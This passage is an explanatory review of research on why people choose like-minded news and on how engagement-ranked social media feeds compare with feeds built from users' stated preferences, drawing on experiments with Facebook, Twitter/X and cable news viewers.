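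In an earlier working paper from the same project, *Do People Value More Informative News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2019) told some participants that the *New York Times* had reported both of the budget office's findings on the healthcare bill. They came to think the newspaper was less likely to suppress facts, yet their demand for one of its articles fell by 3.5 percentage points. The fall came mainly from people who had expected the *Times* to leave out facts that hurt their own party's case. In another experiment, learning that CNN had made a false claim about why the CIA withdrew a spy from Russia did not reduce demand for a CNN article.

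The comparison group for the *Times* result never learned how the newspaper had covered the report, so its members may have wanted the article out of curiosity. A replication designed to address this problem still found a fall of 4.7 points. However, the 2024 study has replaced the working paper, and its design is better because all participants learned something about the *Herald*'s coverage.

### Fact-checking for Democrats

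The newsletter experiment cannot completely rule out delegation, because leaving out a fact changes which news a reader gets, and some people might have wanted a newspaper to select facts for them. When the researchers asked a separate group why the *Herald* had given only one figure, 54% mentioned political bias and only 2% mentioned anything like delegation, but people may not be aware of all their motives.

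Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021), in *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, avoided this problem by keeping the articles the same. In early 2021 they offered Biden voters a newsletter with the top three stories from MSNBC about Biden's economic relief plan. For half of the participants, they also promised to check every story and flag any inaccuracies. A reader who cares only about accuracy has no reason to refuse the extra information, since she can ignore the flags.

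Overall, fact-checking raised sign-ups by only 1.4 percentage points from 49.7%, which was not statistically significant, even though people expected the checked newsletter to be more accurate. Among those offered the ordinary newsletter, 59% expected at least one of the three stories to contain an error, so the small effect was not due to people thinking MSNBC needed no checking.

The small average effect combined two opposite reactions. Among people who described themselves as very liberal, about a third of the sample, fact-checking reduced sign-ups by 6.2 percentage points from 59.7%. Among the rest, it increased sign-ups by 4.5 points from 45%. Both groups thought fact-checking made the newsletter more accurate, and by similar amounts. The very liberal group wanted the newsletter less even though they thought it was more accurate, which is difficult to explain without something like a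 desire to have their beliefs confirmed.

Among participants who were offered Fox News stories instead, fact-checking raised sign-ups by 10 percentage points, from 34.3%. This result doesn't separate the motives, since a Democrat could welcome the corrections because they value accuracy or because they enjoy seeing Fox News corrected.

I would treat the split among the MSNBC group as a strong hint, not an established finding. The plan the researchers registered before collecting data did not include dividing people by strength of ideology. They also departed from the plan by basing their main results on the 56% of respondents who passed an attention check. Everyone in the study had voted for Biden, so it provides no evidence of how Republicans would react.

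### Choosing between sources when nothing is at stake but money

People can also favour agreeable sources without enjoying agreement or distrusting the alternative. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, paid people to guess correctly whether a hidden colour was green or orange. Participants knew how likely each colour was and, before guessing, chose to consult one of two computerised sources, one that leaned towards green and one that leaned towards orange. The instructions explained exactly how each source worked. Participants therefore had no reason to care which colour was right or to wonder which source was trustworthy.

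Which source was better depended on the type of bias. In one version of the task, sources could make false reports. Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being green, and the green-leaning source always reports green when the answer is green, but also does so half the time when the answer is orange. The orange-leaning source does the reverse. Someone who follows the green-leaning source will be right 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time. The orange-leaning source is useless to her, because green is still slightly more likely even after it reports orange, so she should guess green whatever it reports and will be right 70% of the time.

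In the other version, sources never report anything false but sometimes stay silent. The green-leaning source reveals the answer 90% of the time when it is green and 60% of the time when it is orange, and the figures are swapped for the orange-leaning source. The orange-leaning source is now better, because when it stays silent the answer is very likely green. Overall, she will be right 97% of the time with that source, compared with 93% with the green-leaning one. A careful person should therefore pick the source that agrees with her expectations in the first version and the one that disagrees in the second.

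Many participants did not switch between sources. According to Charness and colleagues' 2018 working paper, people who always chose the agreeing source were as common as those who chose correctly, and about twice as common as those who always chose the disagreeing source. Compared with guessing from the odds alone, choosing the better source improved accuracy about seven times as much as choosing the worse one.

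Participants usually knew which rule they were following and thought it was a good one. Those who scored poorly on reasoning tests were more likely to rely on such rules. Charness and colleagues conclude that confirmation-seeking can come from an error in reasoning about how useful a biased source is. The experiment doesn't show how far this applies to politics, where people do have feelings about the answer and seldom know how often a source is wrong.

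A clear difference in reliability can overcome the tendency to choose agreeable sources. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) ran a similar experiment in which one source was sometimes more reliable than the other. When the more reliable source leaned against what people already expected, they still chose it about three-quarters of the time. They chose it even when their expectation was so strong that the other source would have been more useful. They seem to have followed a different simple rule, choosing whichever source was most reliable. That rule would lead real readers to the same newspaper only if they agreed on which one was most reliable.

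### Mistaken forecasts of discomfort

Even readers who choose news for pleasure may misjudge what they will enjoy. Charles Dorison, Julia Minson and Todd Rogers tested this in 2019 in five studies with nearly 2,500 people. In one, people who had voted for Hillary Clinton expected to feel worse watching Donald Trump's inaugural address than those who watched it actually felt. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the other party.

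This was partly because people underestimated how much they would agree with and expected the other side's arguments to be more extreme than they were. When the researchers corrected these forecasts, participants became more willing to look at opposing views.

This complicates the belief confirmation motive, because people may avoid the other side when they wrongly expect to dislike the experience, as well as when they would actually dislike it. The newsletter experiment could not separate these two reasons, because participants chose based on what they expected from the *Herald*, before they had received any issues.

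### What a choice says about the chooser

The reader who clicks the column by a writer on her own side may do so because she enjoys being agreed with. If so, her click is good evidence that she wants agreement, at least for the moment, and similar columns will give her more of it.

If a reader clicks on an agreeable column because she trusts the writer, she values accuracy, and the click mainly shows who she thinks will provide it. She could be wrong about that. An observer who mistook the click for a taste for agreement and sent her ever more agreeable columns might give her less of the accuracy she wanted. She would also have no easy way to notice, because the columns would seem more and more reliable to her.

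Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone draw a related distinction when they consider whether people benefit from outlets that cater to them. If readers want different things from the news, they are better off when each can find an outlet that suits them. If they start with different beliefs about the facts, at least some of them are mistaken. Catering to both sides may then lead more people to follow the news, because more of them can find an outlet they like, but the news they get is less informative. Depending on which effect is larger, readers can end up better or worse informed.

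The laboratory results and the mistaken forecasts also show that some choices of agreeable news are partly mistakes. A reader who wants the right answer but follows a bad rule for choosing sources would probably choose differently if she saw the arithmetic. A reader who avoids the other side because she expects it to make her miserable might change her mind after trying it.

An observer could try to find out which case applies by changing one belief at a time, as the newsletter experiment did, and seeing whether the choice changes. This works better for groups than for individuals, because a share of 0.41 for accuracy could describe a population in which everyone has both motives, or one in which some people want only accuracy and others want only to be agreed with.

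## What happens when people are offered news from the other side?

Many people accept it if it is free and takes one click. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) offered Americans subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets on Facebook, and about half subscribed to at least one. Chopra, Haaland and Roth's newsletter experiment measured only whether people signed up, but Levy also recorded what Facebook then showed participants, which news sites they visited and what they later thought of the two parties.

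### An offer at the end of a survey

Levy recruited participants in February and March 2018 through Facebook advertisements for a Yale University survey. Almost 980,000 people saw the advertisements, and 37,494 were in the sample. Near the end of the survey, Levy randomly assigned participants to be offered four liberal outlets, four conservative outlets or none. The liberal outlets were usually *HuffPost*, MSNBC, the *New York Times* and *Slate*, and the conservative ones were usually Fox News, *National Review*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Times*. If someone already followed one of these, Levy replaced it with another outlet from the same side.

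Participants subscribed by clicking Facebook's usual "Like Page" button, and the outlet's posts could then appear in their feed. Levy didn't pay participants to subscribe, but told them that subscribing could expose them to new perspectives. They could scroll past the posts or unsubscribe at any time.

Of the people offered outlets on their own side, 59% subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% of those offered outlets from the other side. Levy found that in the group that received no offer, only 0.5% subscribed to any of the liberal outlets over the next two weeks, and 0.2% to any of the conservative ones.

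After adjusting for age, sex and the outlets on offer, about 54% of liberals accepted a conservative outlet, while about 35% of conservatives accepted a liberal one. The two lists of outlets were not equally hard to accept, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that liberals are more open-minded. According to Levy's online appendix, liberals mostly passed over Fox News and chose the *Wall Street Journal*. Participants generally preferred outlets they already knew and outlets they considered moderate.

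### From the feed to the website

Levy asked participants who took the survey in Google Chrome on a computer to install a browser extension that recorded their Facebook feed and their visits to news sites. The table covers 1,648 people who kept the extension for at least two weeks and also let Levy see what they shared. The "without an offer" columns show averages for the control group, and the "added by the offer" columns show how much the offer raised the average among everyone who received it, including people who turned it down.

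| Over two weeks | Like-minded outlets, without an offer | Added by the offer | Opposing outlets, without an offer | Added by the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts seen in the feed | 22.6 | +64 | 2.8 | +31 |
| Visits to the outlets' websites | 13.2 | +2.7 | 1.7 | +1.3 |

Offering people opposing outlets increased visits to those outlets' websites by 79%, but only to about three visits in two weeks, compared with the 13 visits people made to like-minded outlets without any encouragement.

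These visits moved the average slant of all the news sites people visited in the direction of the offer. People did not cancel them out by, for example, reading an extra *New York Times* article and then skipping one from another liberal paper. The difference in average slant between people offered liberal outlets and people offered conservative ones was 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. The effect faded over the following weeks but was still detectable after twelve, although many participants had removed the extension by then.

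Sharing of posts from opposing outlets also roughly doubled, again from a low base, and the increase did not come only from people adding hostile comments. But the posts people share from an opposing outlet may not be political. At least 68% of the posts that liberals shared from the liberal outlets were political, compared with 41% of the posts that conservatives shared from the same outlets. Conservatives were much more likely than liberals to share *HuffPost* articles from sections such as parenting. The conservative outlets had no gap that large between liberals and conservatives.

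### Warmer feelings, unchanged opinions

About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants took a second survey. Levy used it to measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party rather than disagreement with its policies. One question asked participants to rate their feelings towards each party from 0 to 100.

Offering people opposing outlets rather than like-minded ones reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, and by an estimated 0.06 among those who subscribed. On the 0 to 100 scale, the gap between how people felt about the two parties narrowed by 0.58 degrees for everyone who received the offer and 0.96 for subscribers. In the United States, that gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which respondents are counted.

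The offers barely changed political opinions. People offered conservative news ended up 0.005 standard deviations more conservative than people offered liberal news, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect bigger than 0.8% of the difference in opinion between liberals and conservatives. Levy's final manuscript and the appendix to the published article give the same estimates for both feelings and opinions.

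The result for feelings is the less certain of the two. More than half the original participants skipped the second survey, and people who had received an offer were slightly more likely to skip it than those who had not. When Levy reweighted the answers to resemble the American population, the estimate stayed at 0.03 but became too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

If the effect is real, it's not obvious how it came about. Participants did no better on questions about recent news and didn't come to see the other party as less extreme. The largest change was in how hard they found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy suggests that people learned why the other side holds its positions but didn't find those reasons important enough to change their own minds.

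Exposure to the other side also did not make people more enthusiastic about balance as an ideal. Levy asked participants whether they would "like" or share a post saying that the search for truth requires both sides of a story. People who had received opposing outlets were no more willing than other participants to do either.

### How Facebook's algorithm diluted the choice

People who received the like-minded offer saw about twice as many additional posts as people who received the opposing offer. They had subscribed to more outlets, which explains some of the difference. Facebook's ranking algorithm, which selects and orders the posts in each person's feed, explains more of it. Levy separated the causes by treating the number of posts as a product of three factors:

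posts seen = new subscriptions × share of the feed per subscription × total posts in the feed

The appendix gives average values for 1,059 people whose feeds the extension recorded for two weeks:

Opposing outlets: 1.535 × 0.966% × 2,043 ≈ 30 posts

Like-minded outlets: 2.040 × 1.426% × 2,292 ≈ 67 posts

(A caption in Levy's July 2020 draft describes these as posts per day, but the later version corrects this to two weeks.)

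Facebook's algorithm gave opposing outlets less space in people's feeds, even when people had subscribed to them. Each subscription to a like-minded outlet filled about 1.4% of a person's feed, while each subscription to an opposing outlet filled just under 1%, or about a third less. If Facebook had given opposing outlets the same share, people who received the opposing offer would have seen about 45 posts from those outlets instead of 30.

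That accounts for 40% of the gap between 30 and 67. Another 27% is because people subscribed to fewer opposing outlets, and 10% is because they seemed to use Facebook less after the opposing offer. The remaining 23% comes from these factors multiplying one another. The drop in Facebook use is uncertain, but if it is real, it would give the company a commercial reason to show people less news from the other side.

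Facebook's algorithm could have produced this result without penalising opposing views, because it ranked posts using signals correlated with politics, such as a person's past behaviour and social network. It may also have learned from how people reacted to the new outlets. In the first week, people offered like-minded outlets saw 106% more posts from those outlets than people offered opposing outlets saw from theirs, and in the second week they saw about 140% more. Levy found no evidence that the algorithm also picked articles within an outlet to suit the reader's politics.

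Advertising may explain some of the gap, since outlets can pay Facebook to promote their posts to particular users. The gap shrank a little when Levy removed posts that looked like advertisements. The algorithm's part in the gap also seemed to come mainly from the liberals in the sample, though there were too few people to be sure. Levy could not tell whether that was due to the liberals themselves or to the outlets they received. These findings describe Facebook in early 2018.

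Still, these people had made an explicit choice, and a system that predicted their behaviour partly undid it. The prediction may have been accurate, since a person can want the *Wall Street Journal* in her feed when someone asks her about new perspectives and then ignore its posts when she opens Facebook on the bus. In that case, the algorithm favoured her momentary preference over one she had expressed more deliberately. She would have had trouble noticing, because the feed doesn't show which posts the algorithm has left out.

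### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Levy's participants could ignore the news at every stage. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla instead paid committed Fox News viewers to watch CNN. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they began with registered voters who watched Fox News for at least 500 minutes a month and CNN for less than 30. Fortune (2022) reports that the final sample of 763 people typically watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week. About 92% of them called themselves Republicans.

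Broockman and Kalla randomly chose more than 300 of these viewers and offered them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020, shortly before the presidential election. The viewers took regular quizzes to check that they were paying attention. They watched nearly six hours a week, which would have earned them almost $90.

PolitiFact reports that after four weeks, these viewers knew more about Donald Trump's positions and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden than the control group. They also became somewhat more critical of Trump and other Republican politicians. Broockman described viewers who still liked Trump but had begun to think he could handle the coronavirus better.

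The researchers, whose study the *Journal of Politics* published in 2025, attribute the changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that this means a network reports or omits information depending on whether it helps the network's side. A Fox News viewer who turns to CNN therefore hears about events that Fox News has barely covered, as well as different opinions about events both networks cover. PoliSciData's summary of the study, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, notes that attitudes became more moderate on the subjects CNN had covered. Theories of motivated reasoning, in which people argue themselves out of unwelcome facts, would predict the opposite.

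An earlier experiment on Twitter did find that kind of backlash. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid people to follow automated accounts that reposted messages from opinion leaders on the other side, and participants' views moved further away from those messages. Levy suggests the payment was partly responsible, because it led people to read things they would normally avoid and that made them angry. But the Fox News viewers were also paid, and they moved towards the other side. The type of content may matter more, since a month of news reports contains more unfamiliar facts than a stream of messages from politicians and commentators.

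The CNN experiment is better evidence about the effects of opposing news than about demand for it. It paid participants $15 an hour to watch CNN, so only viewing that continued after the payments stopped could show that they wanted to watch it. Participants also didn't have to give up their usual channel. Truth or Fiction quotes Broockman and Kalla as saying that they never explicitly told people to stop watching Fox News, so a participant could watch CNN for the money and record Fox News for later.

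Broockman doubts that many people would watch the other side's news without being paid. He told Poynter (2022) that partisan media has power partly because its consumers "don't want to watch alternatives". The experiment can't confirm this, however, because it had no group of viewers who were encouraged to watch CNN but not paid.

### Free access in China

Making news free does not always lead people to read it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, but access alone did not lead them to read the foreign news that the Chinese government blocks. Levy's explanation is that people passively keep visiting the sites in their bookmarks, search results and feeds, so a newly available site makes little difference unless something brings it to their attention.

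Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read the foreign news, and those students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. This suggests that many of the others had never found out whether they would value it. But foreign news in a censored country differs from an opposing party's news in the United States, because it offers facts that readers can't easily get elsewhere and doesn't necessarily contradict their loyalties.

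### Inertia or reluctance?

People may see little news from the other side because of habit and poor access, in which case they would take more if it were easier to get. Or they may not want it, and may accept it only when someone nudges or pays them.

Levy's results mostly support the first explanation. Close to half the participants accepted opposing outlets that almost nobody sought out unprompted, and few unsubscribed in the first two weeks. Their wider reading also shifted, with no sign that they tried to restore its old slant. People with a strong motive to confirm their beliefs would be expected to decline the offer or make up for it in their other reading. The students in Beijing kept up their reading, which also supports the first explanation.

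The comparison with the control group is limited, however, because its members also had little reason to add more outlets from their own side during those two weeks. Their inaction shows that people rarely change their subscriptions, whatever an outlet's slant. The difference between 59% and 48% is a fairer measure of reluctance, and it is modest.

Other findings are more consistent with reluctance. Slightly more than half of the people offered news from the other side declined, even though accepting was free and took one click. People who had stronger ideologies or were more certain of their opinions were especially likely to decline. Those who accepted tended to choose the milder outlets, but still visited opposing sites much less than people normally visit like-minded ones.

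The payments to Fox News viewers could fit either explanation, inertia or reluctance. Someone who watches a channel for 14 hours a week has a strong habit as well as a strong preference, and changing that habit takes far more effort than clicking a button. Inertia seems to explain a good deal for Facebook users with moderate views, while reluctance probably explains more for committed partisans.

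Neither experiment used a typical sample, so it is harder to say how many people belong in each group. Fewer than 4% of the people who saw Levy's advertisements ended up in the study. Participants followed politics more closely than the average American, and about twice as many had supported Hillary Clinton as Donald Trump. The results on feeds and website visits come only from the roughly 5% who let a researcher monitor their browsing, and they had accepted the offers at a higher rate than everyone else. The general public would probably accept opposing outlets less often than Levy's participants did. By contrast, Broockman and Kalla selected people who watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN, so many conservatives would be easier to persuade to try another channel than their participants were.

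The way Levy presented the offer probably raised acceptance too. It came from university researchers at the end of a survey about politics, with a reminder that subscribing could bring new perspectives. People who like to think of themselves as open-minded might have accepted for that reason alone, just as they might tell a pollster that they want both sides. The study had no group that received the same offer in neutral words, so there's no way to tell how many people did so.

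Wanting to make a good impression is less likely to explain the website visits weeks later. By the second survey, only 40% of those who had received an offer said they remembered whether they had liked a page and which one, and many of them had misunderstood the question. Most people were probably clicking on articles because they saw them in their feed.

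## Does a feed built from what users say they want differ from one built from clicks?

Yes, but in the most direct test so far, the feed built from what users said they wanted was not more balanced. When researchers re-sorted people's Twitter feeds by which tweets they said they wanted, the feeds became less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side.

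### How engagement ranking works

A social media company has far more posts than anyone will read, so it needs a rule for which to show first. With engagement ranking, its software predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each post. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

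The weights can matter as much as the predictions. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, describes a file that came with the code Twitter released in 2023. If the file is accurate, a like counted for half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. Leaving out the other predictions, a tweet's score in units of one retweet would be

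score = 0.5 × P(like) + P(retweet) + 27 × P(reply)

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a dog, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.1% chance of replying. For an insult aimed at a senator, the chances are 4%, 0.5% and 1%. If a like is weighted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 27, whether furious or friendly, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027, or about 0.09, and the insult scores 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.27, or about 0.30. The insult ranks first because it is more likely to get a reply, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

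X, formerly Twitter, released new code in January 2026, PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The basic method is the same. In xAI's documentation, *x algorithm*, a model based on the company's Grok language model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and a weighted combination of these probabilities gives the score. According to *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, outsiders still can't reproduce the rankings because the release leaves out the training data and the final model.

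### An audit of Twitter

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users choose whom to follow, so any difference between the two sets shows the algorithm's effect beyond that choice.

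Participants then went through all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged how the author felt, how the tweet made them feel and whether it was political. If it was, they also judged which way it leaned and whether it expressed hostility towards the side its author opposed. Lastly, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

Tweets in the engagement feed were more partisan and more hostile than those in the chronological feed, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They left people feeling worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. The language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets and produced a similar pattern, which served as a check on whether participants had misjudged tweets they disagreed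 with.

Participants wanted the engagement algorithm's personalised picks only slightly more than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's picks less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so behaviour and stated preference conflicted on politics.

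### Sorting the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no. Each person's feed was their ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. They also tried a variant that took half a point off any hostile tweet. Because the original scores were whole numbers, the deduction only changed the order of tweets that had been tied.

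The table gives each feed's difference from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Engagement feed | Stated-preference feed | Variant with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the side the author opposes | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about their opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
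| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Readers wanting such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The numbers in the bottom row are large by construction, because the researchers picked the tweets people had said yes to. The other rows of the stated-preference column look encouraging. This feed was slightly angrier and more partisan than the chronological one, but much milder than Twitter's.

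The stated-preference feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement feed, but almost as much towards the reader's opponents (33% of political tweets, compared with 34%). It also had a larger share of political tweets from the reader's own side, and a smaller share from the opposing side, than either of the other two feeds.

A feed can therefore become less partisan on average while becoming more one-sided. Suppose a liberal's feed has three fiercely partisan tweets from the left, three equally partisan ones from the right, and four non-political ones. If she says she doesn't want the three from the right and non-political tweets replace them, all the political tweets left in her feed are from the left, yet its average partisanship falls by half because Milli and colleagues count a non-political tweet as zero.

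Asking people what they wanted, one tweet at a time, produced a calmer feed that was more favorable to their own side, not a balanced one. This weakens the idea that one-sided feeds come mainly from algorithms exploiting careless clicks, since these participants had considered each tweet and answered a question about it.

The result has limits, because the analysis was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked. A liberal who would have welcomed a polite conservative argument may not have had one to choose. About 77% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. Only 2% said their main reason for using Twitter was to see different points of view, while 49% said it was entertainment and 36% said it was to stay informed.

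Some of the hostility seems to have been easy to remove. Only 17% of the variant's political tweets were hostile to the reader's opponents, about half the share in the other feeds, and the share from the reader's own side did not increase. Participants wanted the variant's tweets just as much. However, they had only three possible answers, so many tweets were tied, and a finer scale might have shown a slight preference for the hostile ones. The researchers also chose the penalty themselves, so the result shows that a designer can add a rule against hostility without making the feed much less like what users say they want, but it doesn't show that users would ask for the rule.

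### Why ratings on Facebook pointed the other way

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), a study of Facebook, suggests that relying on stated preferences would make feeds less biased towards the user's own group. Its premise is that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly than when they stop to think, so an algorithm that learns from quick choices should pick up more of that favouritism.

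They first tested this with 981 people, who each chose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. People rushed by a fast countdown and a warning that time was short were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For people with plenty of time, the figure was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

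A second experiment with 753 white men gave weaker support. Neither their rushed nor their unrushed choices showed clear favouritism, but the algorithm trained on the rushed ones again favoured own-group recommendations more. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes much of the noise, so a small bias can be more visible in its rankings than in the choices themselves.

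In the Facebook study, 662 American users shared their screens on a video call and rated friends' posts from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Among posts with the same rating, Facebook placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average than those by other friends. Among 200 users in India, the gap between Hindus and Muslims was similar, at 1.11 places. The researchers detected no bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, and they attribute this to people thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which post to like. The feed and the friend suggestions differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

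Agan and colleagues' figures for a subgroup of 104 users suggest that sorting Facebook's feed by users' ratings would have made the top of it more racially mixed, although the study did not re-rank anyone's feed. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts each user rated highest, compared with 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed and 59.9% of the last ten the user had reacted to or commented on. The 59.9% partly reflects Facebook's ranking, since people can only react to posts they see.

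Milli and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because people favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race. This is plausible, since a liberal who skips conservative tweets might well defend doing so after thinking about it, but few people would defend skipping a friend's post because of the friend's race.

A difference in how the studies define a group may matter just as much. Agan and colleagues sorted Facebook posts by who wrote them, so a post from another group could be an inoffensive holiday photo. Milli and colleagues sorted tweets by which way readers thought they leaned politically, so readers were likely to disagree with a tweet from the other side. The Facebook posts also came from friends, whom the users had already chosen to hear from.

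People may also hide racial preferences more carefully than political ones. Agan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their result, because none of the 50 participants they asked guessed that the study was about race. To hide a bias, participants would also have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts. Deliberate concealment is therefore unlikely, though a participant could still have been a little generous to each post without keeping count. To separate these explanations, a study would need to have the same people rate the same posts, and record both the writer's race and the post's politics.

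### Rating one post and designing a whole feed

Both studies asked people about one post at a time, which made it hard for them to ask for a balanced mix. Suppose a reader wants two of her ten tweets to come from the other side, but enjoys each of those slightly less than the other eight. If software sorts tweets by her honest ratings, she will get none from the other side as long as her own side supplies ten she likes more.

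People can express that wish when they design a whole feed. Besides the scrolling and coin tasks described in the first section, Kim and colleagues asked participants to build a news feed for a fictional person. Participants favoured trustworthy and diverse sources but also included posts the person would find relevant or entertaining. They considered the resulting feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one that maximised engagement. But the group was small and specially selected, and it is easier to choose a varied feed for someone else than for oneself.

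People also give more high-minded answers to general questions about what platforms should do than to questions about particular posts. Rathje and colleagues, in *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, surveyed 511 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender and race or ethnicity. Respondents thought divisive, negative and outraged posts were likely to go viral but shouldn't.

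The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit disliked the algorithm's political picks, which fits this. Yet a third of the political tweets in the feed built from their own answers attacked their opponents. This comparison is loose because the two groups were different people. Still, someone can oppose hostility in general and make an exception for a funny tweet about a politician she can't stand. Both answers would be stated preferences, and a company would build a different feed from each.

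### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The first large experiments that changed what social media feeds show had no detectable effect on polarisation. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others and showed others less from like-minded sources. It was reasonable to expect an effect, because Levy had found that Facebook's algorithm gave opposing outlets less space even after people subscribed to them. And if people dislike parts of what engagement ranking shows them, changing the ranking might improve how they feel about politics.

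A 2023 experiment on X offers one explanation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had been using the chronological feed, which users have to select.

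A user's choice of feed on X is a form of stated preference, and the experiment overrode it for some people. People used X more when they got the feed they had opted out of. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, 82% of those switched to the algorithmic one kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The users switched to the algorithmic feed also became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. People switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their views, much like the Facebook and Instagram users in 2020.

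Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing even if those users switched back. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never moved. The researchers could not rule out a further cause, that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to an algorithm.

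The proposed mechanism, if correct, complicates the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues used the list of accounts people follow as a record of deliberate choice, but they acknowledge that an engagement algorithm shapes that list over time. A feed built from what people say they want may therefore still reflect what they clicked on in the past.

The algorithmic feed on X was sometimes less one-sided than the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats saw in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed. But the algorithmic feed also contained a much smaller share of posts by news organisations (11%, compared with 27%) and a larger share by political activists (27%, compared with 22%).

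Other researchers have left the companies' algorithms in place and used browser extensions to rearrange the results. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this on X with 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. For a week, the researchers moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down some people's feeds, and those people's feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, adding such posts cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees.

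Neither change had a statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. But Piccardi and colleagues note that the differences were all in the direction expected if hostile posts increase engagement, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest loss.

The largest experiment of this kind, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. Together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

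The increase on X is the most surprising result, because an engagement-based ranking should be hard to beat on time spent. It may not hold today, since this experiment and the two others on X all ended before the company released its Grok-based system. They also differ from the stated-preference feed because the researchers decided which posts were good for people instead of asking each user what they wanted.

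One of the five rankings came close to what many people ask for in surveys. It added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each user's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced hostility between the parties by 0.044 standard deviations, the most of the five, though people learned no more about the news. They also rated their experience of social media 0.068 standard deviations worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the added articles displaced posts they valued. Both effects are small, but a company that judged the change by its users' reported experience would have had reason to drop it.

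## When does a choice show what a person wants on reflection?

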